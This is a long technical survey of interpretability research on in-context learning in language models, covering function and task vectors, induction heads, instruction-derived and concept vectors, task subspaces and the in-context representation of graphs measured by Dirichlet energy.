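| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

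For capitals, the calculated vector did almost twice as well as ordinary prompting. GPT-J evidently could select the last country and name its capital, but it often failed to do both when given ten demonstrations. For translation, the calculated vector did much worse, scoring 0.06 compared with 0.45 for ordinary prompting. It also failed on the past-tense and plural tasks, but even the vectors extracted directly from demonstrations of these tasks did badly, so the problem can't lie only in the addition and subtraction.

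Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms, and that vectors combine well when one triggers selection and the other triggers transformation. The translation result shows that this separation, if it exists, isn't always clean.

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reported similar behaviour in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that process images as well as text. Each demonstration contained a picture, the name of one object in it, and the name of a second object with a certain relation to the first, such as being above it. Instead of shuffling the answers, the researchers used demonstrations that each showed a different relation. They then chose the ten heads with the largest effect for each relation.

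To combine relations, they showed the model a single example of an untrained relation such as "above left". They tested how probable each of four basic vectors (above, below, left and right) made the correct object in that example, and used these probabilities as weights:

v = Σ w_t v_t, where w_t = P(y | x, v_t) / Σ P(y | x, v_t′)

Here x and y are the two objects in the example, and the lower sum runs over all four relations. With the weighted vector, Qwen3-VL answered 45.1% of new queries correctly, compared with 28.7% when it had four demonstrations. For OpenFlamingo the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%. The relation "above and to the left" combines two simpler relations, "above" and "to the left", so it suits a weighted sum better than most.

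Fu and colleagues also trained the basic vectors on labelled examples. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on pictures of objects that did not appear in any of the training was 21.3% with demonstrations, 23.3% with the extracted vectors and 72.2% with the trained ones.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

In a prompt where every answer follows an arrow, function-vector heads and induction heads often both attend to the earlier answers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt examined whether the two groups consist of the same heads.

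They gave every head in 12 models two scores. The function-vector score is the average indirect effect described above. The induction score, which is similar to Olsson and colleagues' test, measures how strongly a head attends to the predicted token in a repeated random sequence. They took the top 2% of heads on each score.

The two sets of heads did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Function-vector heads were usually in slightly deeper layers. But in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked as high on function-vector score.

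Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top function-vector heads and the top induction heads separately, replacing each head's output with its average. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than ablating random heads.

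They then repeated the ablations but kept any head that was also in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and the difference between the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had about the same effect.

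The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on tasks with demonstrations but chose induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Sparing the top function-vector heads also removes the heads with the largest known effect on such tasks from the induction group. The experiment shows that the induction pattern alone is a poor predictor of which heads matter for these tasks in a large model, but it doesn't show that copying from earlier text plays no part in them.

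The result also helps to explain the earlier evidence for induction heads, which relied on how much the loss falls through a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap between them and function-vector heads narrowed as models grew. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, which induction heads can copy, but a list of antonyms contains little to copy.

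Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, add a qualification for small models. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and some on natural text with short, repeated strings of random tokens. The repeated strings made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with demonstrations. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. How active a kind of head is, therefore, is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads ceased to matter above a certain model size, which none of these models exceeds, so the two results are compatible.

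Induction heads develop earlier in training than function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

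They offer two explanations. Induction may help a head learn something more useful, after which the head drops induction. Or the head may keep induction and add other behaviours, so that its induction score falls only because its attention now serves several purposes. They favour the first explanation because heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal by themselves. That explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score, though. One could test it directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

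### Instructions in place of demonstrations

People often give a model a task by describing it, as in "Map a country to its capital city", but a list of countries with their capitals specifies the same task. If the model has one internal representation of that task, both prompts should produce similar function vectors.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that conveyed nothing about the task. They tried strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. All three led to similar sets of heads, and the researchers averaged the results.

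In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% across about 50 tasks. But they came mostly from different heads, so the two mechanisms overlap only in part. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, seven were shared in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. Even four is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

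Adding both vectors at once usually raised accuracy further, which could mean that each contained something the other lacked. But in a control, adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests, so some of the benefit came from making a larger change to the model's activations.

In a more informative experiment, Davidson and colleagues took the heads they had found with instructions and summed their average outputs on demonstrations. They then took the heads they had found with demonstrations and summed their average outputs on instructions. The first combination usually lost less accuracy than the second. The heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the heads that matter for demonstrations seem to contribute less to following instructions.

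Training after pretraining also affects the two kinds of vector differently. Demonstration vectors worked in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Instruction vectors were generally weaker in these models. In the OLMo 2 family, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on human-style preferences between responses. Yet instruction vectors from the fully trained models substantially raised the accuracy of three of the base models. This suggests that those base models could already do the tasks, and that later training mainly improved their ability to derive the right internal signal from an instruction.

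*The Geometry of Prompting* studies the overall arrangement of internal states and reaches a similar conclusion, that different prompting techniques can perform about equally well while relying on distinct mechanisms.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method might still find a shared representation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried one in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted each head's output into words and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one head gave "cities" and "towns" for prompts about capitals, whether the prompt was the phrase "The capital city of Japan is" or a list of examples. The same head gave "companies" for prompts about products and their makers.

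On average across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these "lexical task heads". The threshold was lenient, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten words matched a list of descriptive terms in at least 10% of prompts. The causal tests, in which the researchers patched the heads' average outputs into zero-shot prompts, are more persuasive. Outputs from instructions and demonstrations had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

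These heads also help explain why a model can fail at a task it is able to perform. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer is the manufacturer, Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and a country, and the model answered "America". Prompts like this one activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more. Strengthening the output of the heads for the intended task corrected some of the wrong answers.

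The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang, Li and colleagues chose them by the words the heads encode. A model can use different heads to infer a task from instructions and from demonstrations, and still share other heads that represent the task itself.

### Other formats and languages

Todd and colleagues tried 20 layouts, which all required a free answer and differed only in labels and punctuation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes. They tested four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

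A relation's function vector from open prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An antonym vector from a multiple-choice prompt was therefore closer to a plural vector from the same type of prompt than to an antonym vector from an open prompt.

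To find a more stable representation, the researchers instead looked for heads whose outputs were more alike when two prompts showed the same relation, regardless of format. They tested this on every pair of prompts, then summed the outputs of the best heads to form what they call concept vectors. In all four models, none of the five best heads for concept vectors was among the five best for function vectors.

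Concept vectors vary less with format partly by construction, since the researchers chose the heads for that property. Steering provides an independent test. They gave the model three antonym pairs followed by two pairs of English words and their French translations, and then a new English word. The model normally continued with a translation, and the aim was to make it give the antonym instead. For the query "salty", these are the largest changes in probability, in percentage points:

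| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open questions | first parts of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Each function vector reproduced the format of its source prompts, either along with the relation or instead of it. The bracket appears because the multiple-choice answers began with one. Vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more probable by almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so they seem to encode something like "answer in a foreign language" rather than French in particular.

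Across all seven relations, function vectors had larger effects when the source matched the test format, and concept vectors gave more consistent results when it didn't. But concept vectors had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. They could strengthen a relation already present among the demonstrations but not introduce one.

The heads that drive the answer appear more stable across question formats than their outputs. When Opiełka and colleagues recorded head outputs in open questions and patched them into multiple-choice prompts, they again identified the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads. They suggest that concept-vector heads might detect a relation that function-vector heads then apply. Or the two sets might work independently, with the concept-vector heads serving as a backup that is rarely needed.

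## How examples combine into a vector, and what one vector cannot carry

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, but this doesn't explain how several answers become one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model takes a weighted sum. Under this linear combination conjecture, a task vector works like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt. "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" would merge into one artificial pair, with an input between apple and lime and an output between red and green. If this is right, a task vector should fail wherever a single demonstration would not be enough.

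### A blend of the demonstrations

Dong and colleagues derive the conjecture from simplified transformers with linear attention, which does not normalise attention weights to sum to one. Each prompt has its own random matrix W, and each demonstration pairs a vector x with y = Wx. The model must use the demonstrations to predict y for a new x. Each demonstration takes up three positions, for x, an arrow and y, and the arrow starts as a row of zeros.

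They prove that training can come to rest at weights where the first layer does two things. It joins each x to its own y, and it writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into each arrow position:

x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ

The remaining layers then carry out a form of gradient descent to estimate W. The weights of trained models had the predicted structure.

The evidence from full language models is less direct. Dong and colleagues estimated how much each attention connection affected the loss, and found that just before the layer where task vectors work best, the last arrow drew on all the answers. When they changed one demonstration at a time, changing a later one altered the vector more than changing an earlier one, as an extended version of the theory predicts.

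It is less clear why a model would build such a blend. In the linear models, the arrow vectors did not reduce the error, and prompts without arrows worked just as well. Dong and colleagues suggest that the blend serves as a backup copy when training randomly drops tokens. Developers often train large models without this kind of dropout, so the researchers also suggest that position encodings and normalisation cause similar disturbances.

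### What one demonstration cannot specify

In the one-layer version of the theory, and ignoring constant factors, the model estimates the mapping from the demonstrations as

W′ = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

and answers a query x with W′x. When the prompt contains only the query and a task vector, the sum has a single term:

W′x = ȳx̄ᵀx = (x̄ · x) ȳ

Since x̄ · x is a number, the answer to every query is a multiple of ȳ, so the matrix has rank one.

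Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter, with "a" represented by (1, 0) and "A" by (0, 1). The two demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" together give

W′ = [0 1; 1 0]

which correctly turns each letter into the other. Blending the demonstrations in equal parts gives x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½). The prediction is then (¼, ¼) for both letters, which is equally close to "a" and "A".

In general, a rank-one matrix that turns x into y and y back into x can only copy x or reverse its sign. Its outputs all lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must also return x unchanged, so c is 1 or −1.

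To test this on Llama-7B, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations and with a task vector extracted from them:

| Task | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, vector | Both directions, demonstrations | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
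| Present to gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The first row is the clearest result. With the vector, the model could find the right letter but not the right case. In the next three rows, the model also did worse with the demonstrations when the directions were mixed, so the vector accounts for only part of the drop. The vector still works for copying and antonyms, which are their own inverses. The theory predicts this, provided that the model represents antonyms as roughly opposite vectors.

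Taken literally, though, the theory rules out tasks that the vector can do. A rank-one matrix could not turn "a" into "A" and also "b" into "B", because the two answers point in different directions. Yet the vector scored 0.91 on that task. The language model must therefore get most of the mapping from its own weights and use the vector to select it. This suggests a simpler reason for the failures, which is that a vector can select "make upper case" or "make lower case", but a blend of the two does not indicate which one applies to a given letter.

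Dong and colleagues also injected a separately extracted vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four demonstrations. On the mixed tasks, this raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model by only one to two points over a single injected vector, for example from 70.4% to 72.5% with four demonstrations.

In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) instead let the vector vary with the query. A small trained network computed a vector from the query's hidden state and a summary of ten demonstrations, and this vector was added halfway through the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. With the vector, the model's accuracy at turning present-tense verbs into gerunds was 0.84, close to the 0.89 it reached with demonstrations. At turning past tenses into present tenses, it scored 0.85 with the vector and 0.13 with demonstrations. Ordinary extracted vectors scored no higher than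 0.10 on any task.

However, the network scored only 0.35 on antonyms, compared with 0.80 for demonstrations. Making it twice as wide and training it for twice as long on antonyms alone barely raised the score. Jhingran concludes that a compact signal can trigger a productive rule but cannot replace a list of arbitrary pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of Dong and colleagues, in which antonyms are one of the few easy cases, although the models differ. The network also scored almost zero on tasks left out of its training, so the summary of the demonstrations helped select among trained tasks but did not help construct new ones.

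### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

To avoid the uncontrolled pretraining history of large language models, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems. In the main problem, each prompt has a hidden list of six weights, w, and each demonstration pairs a vector x with the number w · x. The team then extracted and patched task vectors much as Hendel and colleagues had done.

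In a three-layer model, the patched state gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Using demonstrations gave a somewhat lower error. The task weights vary continuously, so the model could not have stored a separate vector for every task in advance. At least in this setting, a task vector can carry something that the model worked out from the prompt.

The vectors formed only under certain conditions:

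- **Format.** They appeared when x and y alternated directly, after a placeholder at the start of the prompt. When the researchers put an arrow between x and y, they found no sign of them. Pretrained models may use the arrow because they have learned what it means, whereas it has no meaning for a model trained from scratch. The linear models of Dong and colleagues did form vectors at the arrows, but each arrow in those models could draw on the whole prompt, including what came after it.
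- **Depth.** Vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers. In an eight-layer model, patching in the extracted state was hardly better than guessing.
- **Number of demonstrations.** Vectors were most distinct just before further demonstrations stopped helping, and then became harder to find.

The deeper models still learned from demonstrations, so a transformer can learn from them without a compact task vector. The information can be spread over several layers or positions.

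Yang, Lin and colleagues then made the vector part of the training objective. For every prompt, they added a second penalty to the usual one:

loss = error with demonstrations + error with the query and the patched state τ

Here τ is the hidden state at a layer the researchers chose in advance. When that layer was in the middle of the network or later, the vector came to work almost as well as the demonstrations. Performance with demonstrations stayed about the same on the main problems and often improved on unfamiliar prompts. When a test changed a and b partway through a prompt for the problem (ax + b) mod 1000, the models trained with the extra penalty adapted much better. They were also more accurate on sequences from artificial grammars when the researchers replaced 4 of 32 answers with random tokens. A compact task vector is therefore useful to a model, even though ordinary training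 doesn't reliably produce one.

### Context first, then aggregation

A plain weighted sum would treat each demonstration separately until the end. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pretrained model Gemma-2 2B works this way on five tasks: copying, capitalisation, past tenses, capital cities and the sports of famous athletes. To cut the connection between two positions, they replaced what the later position received from the earlier one with activations from a prompt of random words.

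They first kept only the connections that a simple sum requires, which run from each input to its own answer and from the answers and the query to the final position. This preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities. When they restored the connections between demonstrations, from inputs to later inputs and from answers to later answers, the model recovered at least 90% of its accuracy on every task when given ten demonstrations. The same connections were sufficient in versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

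Examples combine into a vector in two stages. In the lower half of the network, earlier demonstrations modify the representations of later ones. In the middle and upper layers, the final position gathers the results from the answers, mostly through the function-vector heads.

To find out what the second stage gathers, the researchers altered what passed from the answers to the final position. Substituting other correct country–capital pairs did no harm, but wrong pairs such as "France, London" made the model fail, so accuracy depended on the relation between input and answer rather than the particular words. In the athlete–sport task, however, any pairing of an athlete with a sport preserved over 90% of the accuracy, so it was enough to convey that people go with sports. Whether a demonstration resembled the query also made almost no difference, although an induction-like mechanism would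 have relied on that resemblance.

The first stage matters most when demonstrations are ambiguous. "Put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model still produced the past tense 95% of the time. The simple sum did so only 56% of the time, down from 93% with ordinary verbs, and most of its errors were copies.

The first stage might help by letting the clear examples change how the model represents the ambiguous ones, or the reverse. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the representations of the ambiguous verbs with ones from a prompt where every verb was ambiguous, and accuracy hardly changed. They then replaced the representations of the clear verbs with ones from a prompt where every verb was clear. Accuracy fell sharply, even though those representations seem ideal for demonstrating the past tense. So a clear example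 has to appear alongside ambiguous ones to gain enough influence over the final vector.

The final step could still be a weighted sum, as Dong and colleagues propose. But the terms depend on one another, so the vector is not a simple blend of the demonstrations as they appear in the prompt.

### Answers with several parts

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied when a usable task vector exists and how long its effect lasts. They used Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and prompts in which each demonstration had a "Q:" line and an "A:" line.

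Hidden states from the colon after "A" worked as task vectors. States from the other formatting tokens almost never did, yet a simple probe could identify the task from any of them with nearly perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary between tasks do not explain the probe's accuracy, which stayed high for nine list tasks that used the same words. The model thus carries information about the task throughout the prompt but forms a usable vector mainly where an answer is due. States from the colon after "Q" did have some effect when the researchers moved them to the colon after "A".

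More demonstrations produced better vectors for 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. In Gemma, demonstrations improved the model's counting, but even with 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting may require intermediate steps that a single state does not capture or does not let the model restart.

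For longer answers, one vector could sometimes make the model repeat a task or apply an operation to a whole list. It failed when each part of the answer required a different task, as in "upper, Greece, artists", where the correct answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector induced the first task, but performance on the later ones collapsed.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model forms a new vector at each comma, just before the next part of the answer. They took states from the commas in a prompt with demonstrations and patched them into the matching commas in a prompt without any. The model then got the next part right 20–46% of the time, depending on its size and family. When they patched in the colon's state instead, it was right less than 1% of the time. The comma's state had almost no effect on parts after the next one. Even the best of these results was below the accuracy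 a vector achieves on a single task, so some of the information probably remains at the colon.

These experiments patched one position at one layer, and changing several positions or layers at once might recover more. The researchers found the same pattern with function vectors in Qwen3, but they could not get them to induce tasks at all in Gemma 3, perhaps because Gemma 3's hidden states grow so large in later layers that the added vector has little effect.

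### Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt can also contain demonstrations of different tasks that apply to the same input. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, showed models sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. The researchers call this task superposition, and describe it roughly as a weighted average over tasks:

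P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

A small GPT-2 model trained only on single-task prompts still divided its probability about equally between two tasks when each supplied half of the demonstrations, so the behaviour doesn't require training on mixed prompts.

In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the individual tasks, at positions that reflected the proportions of the mixture. This comes from a two-dimensional plot whose axes the researchers chose to separate the tasks, so the vectors may differ in other ways that the plot leaves out. A more direct test was to build the mixture by hand:

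v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

Patching v into a prompt without demonstrations made both tasks' answers probable. But the model also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the balance between the tasks followed λ less closely. One vector can represent a mixture, but it leaves out part of what the demonstrations provide.

The case-swapping task looks similar to superposition but is harder, because the model has to choose the task that fits each letter. In a superposition, every demonstrated task suits every query, and the model can spread its probability among the answers. The 0.55 accuracy in the case-swapping experiment is about what the model would get by mixing the tasks without choosing between them. Superposition also usually ends once the model has generated the first token of an answer, after which it continues with only one of the tasks.

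### Negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on negation, which depends on sentence structure. They used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word. The other was to identify the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it affects, by copying that part, putting brackets around it or giving its last word.

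Task vectors and function vectors extracted from prompts with ten demonstrations were tested only on sentences that the model handled correctly with demonstrations. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 at finding the negating word. Accuracy at finding its scope ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the format and the type of vector.

The success with negating words may not require much understanding of negation, because the answer was always "not", "no" or "n't" and a vector that favoured these words could score well. The failure with scope is more informative. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble recognising a task with long answers, or may not work out what scope means from the demonstrations. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word. That word depends on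 each sentence's structure, so a vector from other sentences cannot supply it.

### From a single vector to a subspace

A task might instead occupy a small set of directions, with each task at a different point within them. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, develop this idea for linear regression. They suppose that a task's weights w have d coordinates but vary along only r directions:

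w = Uβ

The r columns of the matrix U are the shared directions, and β gives the task's position along them. A model that has these directions needs to estimate only the r numbers in β from the prompt. In this analysis, the main part of the estimation error depends on r, not on the much larger d.

They looked for such a subspace in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. For each query, they ran one prompt with twelve correct demonstrations and one with demonstrations that showed no consistent relation. They then patched all or part of the hidden state at layer 30 from the good run into the bad one:

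| Part of the state patched | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% |
| Selected subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The good prompt itself gave 66.0%, so fewer than 2% of the dimensions recovered 78.8% of the difference. In another test, the researchers replaced this part of the state with the corresponding part from a prompt for a different relation. The model switched to the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2–3% when they replaced random subspaces or subspaces from unrelated tasks.

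The subspace affects the output, but it may not represent the task. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and both runs contained the same query, so the state from the good run could already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues ruled out this possibility in their own experiments by using a dummy query. The same concern applies to the switching test, which used entities that take part in both relations.

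A small subspace could not suffice for every kind of task, and Tang and colleagues do not claim that the whole mechanism is low-dimensional. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves a related limit. When a new family of tasks requires predictions that vary in many more independent ways than the stored task vectors do, the model can predict accurately only if its hidden states leave the subspace those vectors span.

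## Word representations that take the shape of a graph given in the prompt

A task vector is a single hidden state, but Park and colleagues studied how the representations of many words are positioned relative to each other. They asked whether a model represents a familiar word differently when the prompt gives it a new role. For example, if a prompt announces a new product called "strawberry", the model would ideally stop treating the word as the name of a fruit.

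### The graph tracing task

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that link some pairs of nodes. In graph tracing, every node has an ordinary word as its name, and the words have no obvious connection to each other. Here is a 4-by-4 grid of this kind:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | house | box | rock |
| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

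Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other horizontally or vertically in the grid. The researchers start at one word and repeatedly move to a random neighbour of the current word. The prompt lists the words they pass through, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". It doesn't include the grid, and the model has to predict a word that could come next. After "opera", the valid choices are "egg", "plane" and "mango".

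In this prompt, which has no demonstrations or query, each word is both evidence about the grid and something for the model to predict. The layout is random, so the model can't have learned it in pretraining. In this respect the task is more like pairing Apple with 7 than naming the colour of corn.

### From hidden states to a map

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The class means come from the 50 most recent tokens of the walk. With 16 words, each appears only about three times on average in that window, and some might not appear at all. Park and colleagues therefore ran one walk starting from each word.

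Ransome points out in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* that this window still averages over more occurrences for some words than for others. The difference is systematic, because a word in the middle of the grid has four neighbours and a corner word has two, so a random walk visits the middle word twice as often. Ransome instead averaged the last four occurrences of each word and left out words that had not yet appeared. The plots were more stable and showed the same grid.

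The next step is to apply PCA to the class means and plot them along the first two principal components. PCA begins by subtracting the average of all the class means, which removes whatever the words have in common, so the resulting map shows only differences between words. If the model added a task vector for "name a neighbour" equally to every word, it would not show up in the map. A model could therefore have a task vector or a map, either one without the other.

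To measure how well the model predicts the walk, Park and colleagues use rule-following accuracy, which is the total probability the model gives to valid next words:

accuracy = Σ P(w | the walk so far), summed over the neighbours w of the current word

If the current word is "apple" and the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 and "house" 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8. It would also score 0.8 if it gave "bird" 0.8 and "house" 0, so a model can score high without predicting every neighbour. A model that divided the probability equally among the 16 words would score about 0.19.

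### Grids, rings and hexagons

With little context, the class means show no sign of the grid. As the walk gets longer, the plot of the means at layer 26 becomes a recognisable 4-by-4 grid, with neighbouring words close together. The grid is somewhat distorted, with wider spacing in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this distortion to how often the walk visits each word.

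The same effect appeared with a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. The ring prompts used randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk, so the text jumped to an arbitrary place after every second word. In the ring, the influence of ordinary meaning also varied with depth. The representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by about layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

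Results were similar in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, in Llama-3.2-1B, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the ring appeared in the second and third components rather than the first two, and the plots of rings came from intermediate layers while those of grids came from the last layer. Choosing layers and components separately for each case makes it easier to find a plot that shows the expected shape, so the plots need support from a measurement that does not depend on visual judgment.

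Ransome also checked whether the map always lies in the same plane of the model's internal space. Across ten walks with the same words in the same places, the planes were very similar. When Ransome rearranged the same words on the grid, the planes were barely aligned. The model apparently has no general-purpose map that it fills with whatever words the prompt contains.

### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues' numerical measure is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

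E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all i and j

Here hᵢ is the class mean of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum includes each edge twice, once in each direction. Low energy means that words linked in the graph are close together in the model's internal space.

The words "apple", "bird", "milk" and "house" form a ring in the corner of the grid above. Suppose their class means are two-dimensional and lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. In the first arrangement, the words go round the square in the order of the ring. In the second, "milk" and "house" have swapped places, so two of the ring's edges run along the square's diagonals.

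| Edge | Squared distance, in order | Squared distance, crossed |
|---|---|---|
| apple–bird | 1 | 1 |
| bird–milk | 1 | 2 |
| milk–house | 1 | 1 |
| house–apple | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 |
| Energy, with each edge counted twice | 8 | 12 |

The arrangement that matches the graph has the lower energy. But the lowest possible energy is zero, and the model could reach it by giving all four words the same representation, which would encode nothing about the graph. Energy can also fall without any change of shape. Halving the side lengths of the first square, for example, would reduce its energy from 8 to 2.

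Park and colleagues give several reasons to think that this trivial solution does not explain their results: the energy never reached zero, the plots show words in distinct positions, and the model predicted the walk well. These points rule out a complete collapse but not shrinkage, because plots of a small grid and a large one look the same once the axes are rescaled. In a further test that addresses shrinkage, they subtracted the mean from the representations and divided by their standard deviation, which fixes the overall spread. The energy curves kept their general form but became noisier, especially for rings.

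Lepori and colleagues solve the same problem by dividing the energy by the total squared distance between all pairs of words, neighbours or not. For the square, this total is 16, so the first arrangement scores 0.5 and the crossed one 0.75. Halving the size of the square leaves both scores unchanged. If all four words were equally far apart, the score would be 0.67, since four of the six pairs are neighbours.

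Energy also leaves out the distances between words that are not neighbours. Lepori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the correlation between distances in the model and distances in the graph across all pairs of words. The correlation is 1 for the first arrangement of the square and −0.5 for the crossed one.

Tests of Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. In general, the normalised energy fell and the correlation rose as the context grew, so the original result does not depend on one family of models or on the raw energy. However, longer context does not always improve the map. In OLMo 2, the representations of words on a 16-word line quickly took the line's shape but lost it later in the prompt, and the smallest Gemma model developed a 5-by-5 grid less regularly than the others.

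### Which comes first

Park and colleagues plotted energy and accuracy against context length. Energy fell first and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. The order was the same for all three graphs and in the other models. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and this speed-up came later for larger graphs. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the grid experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and reports an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

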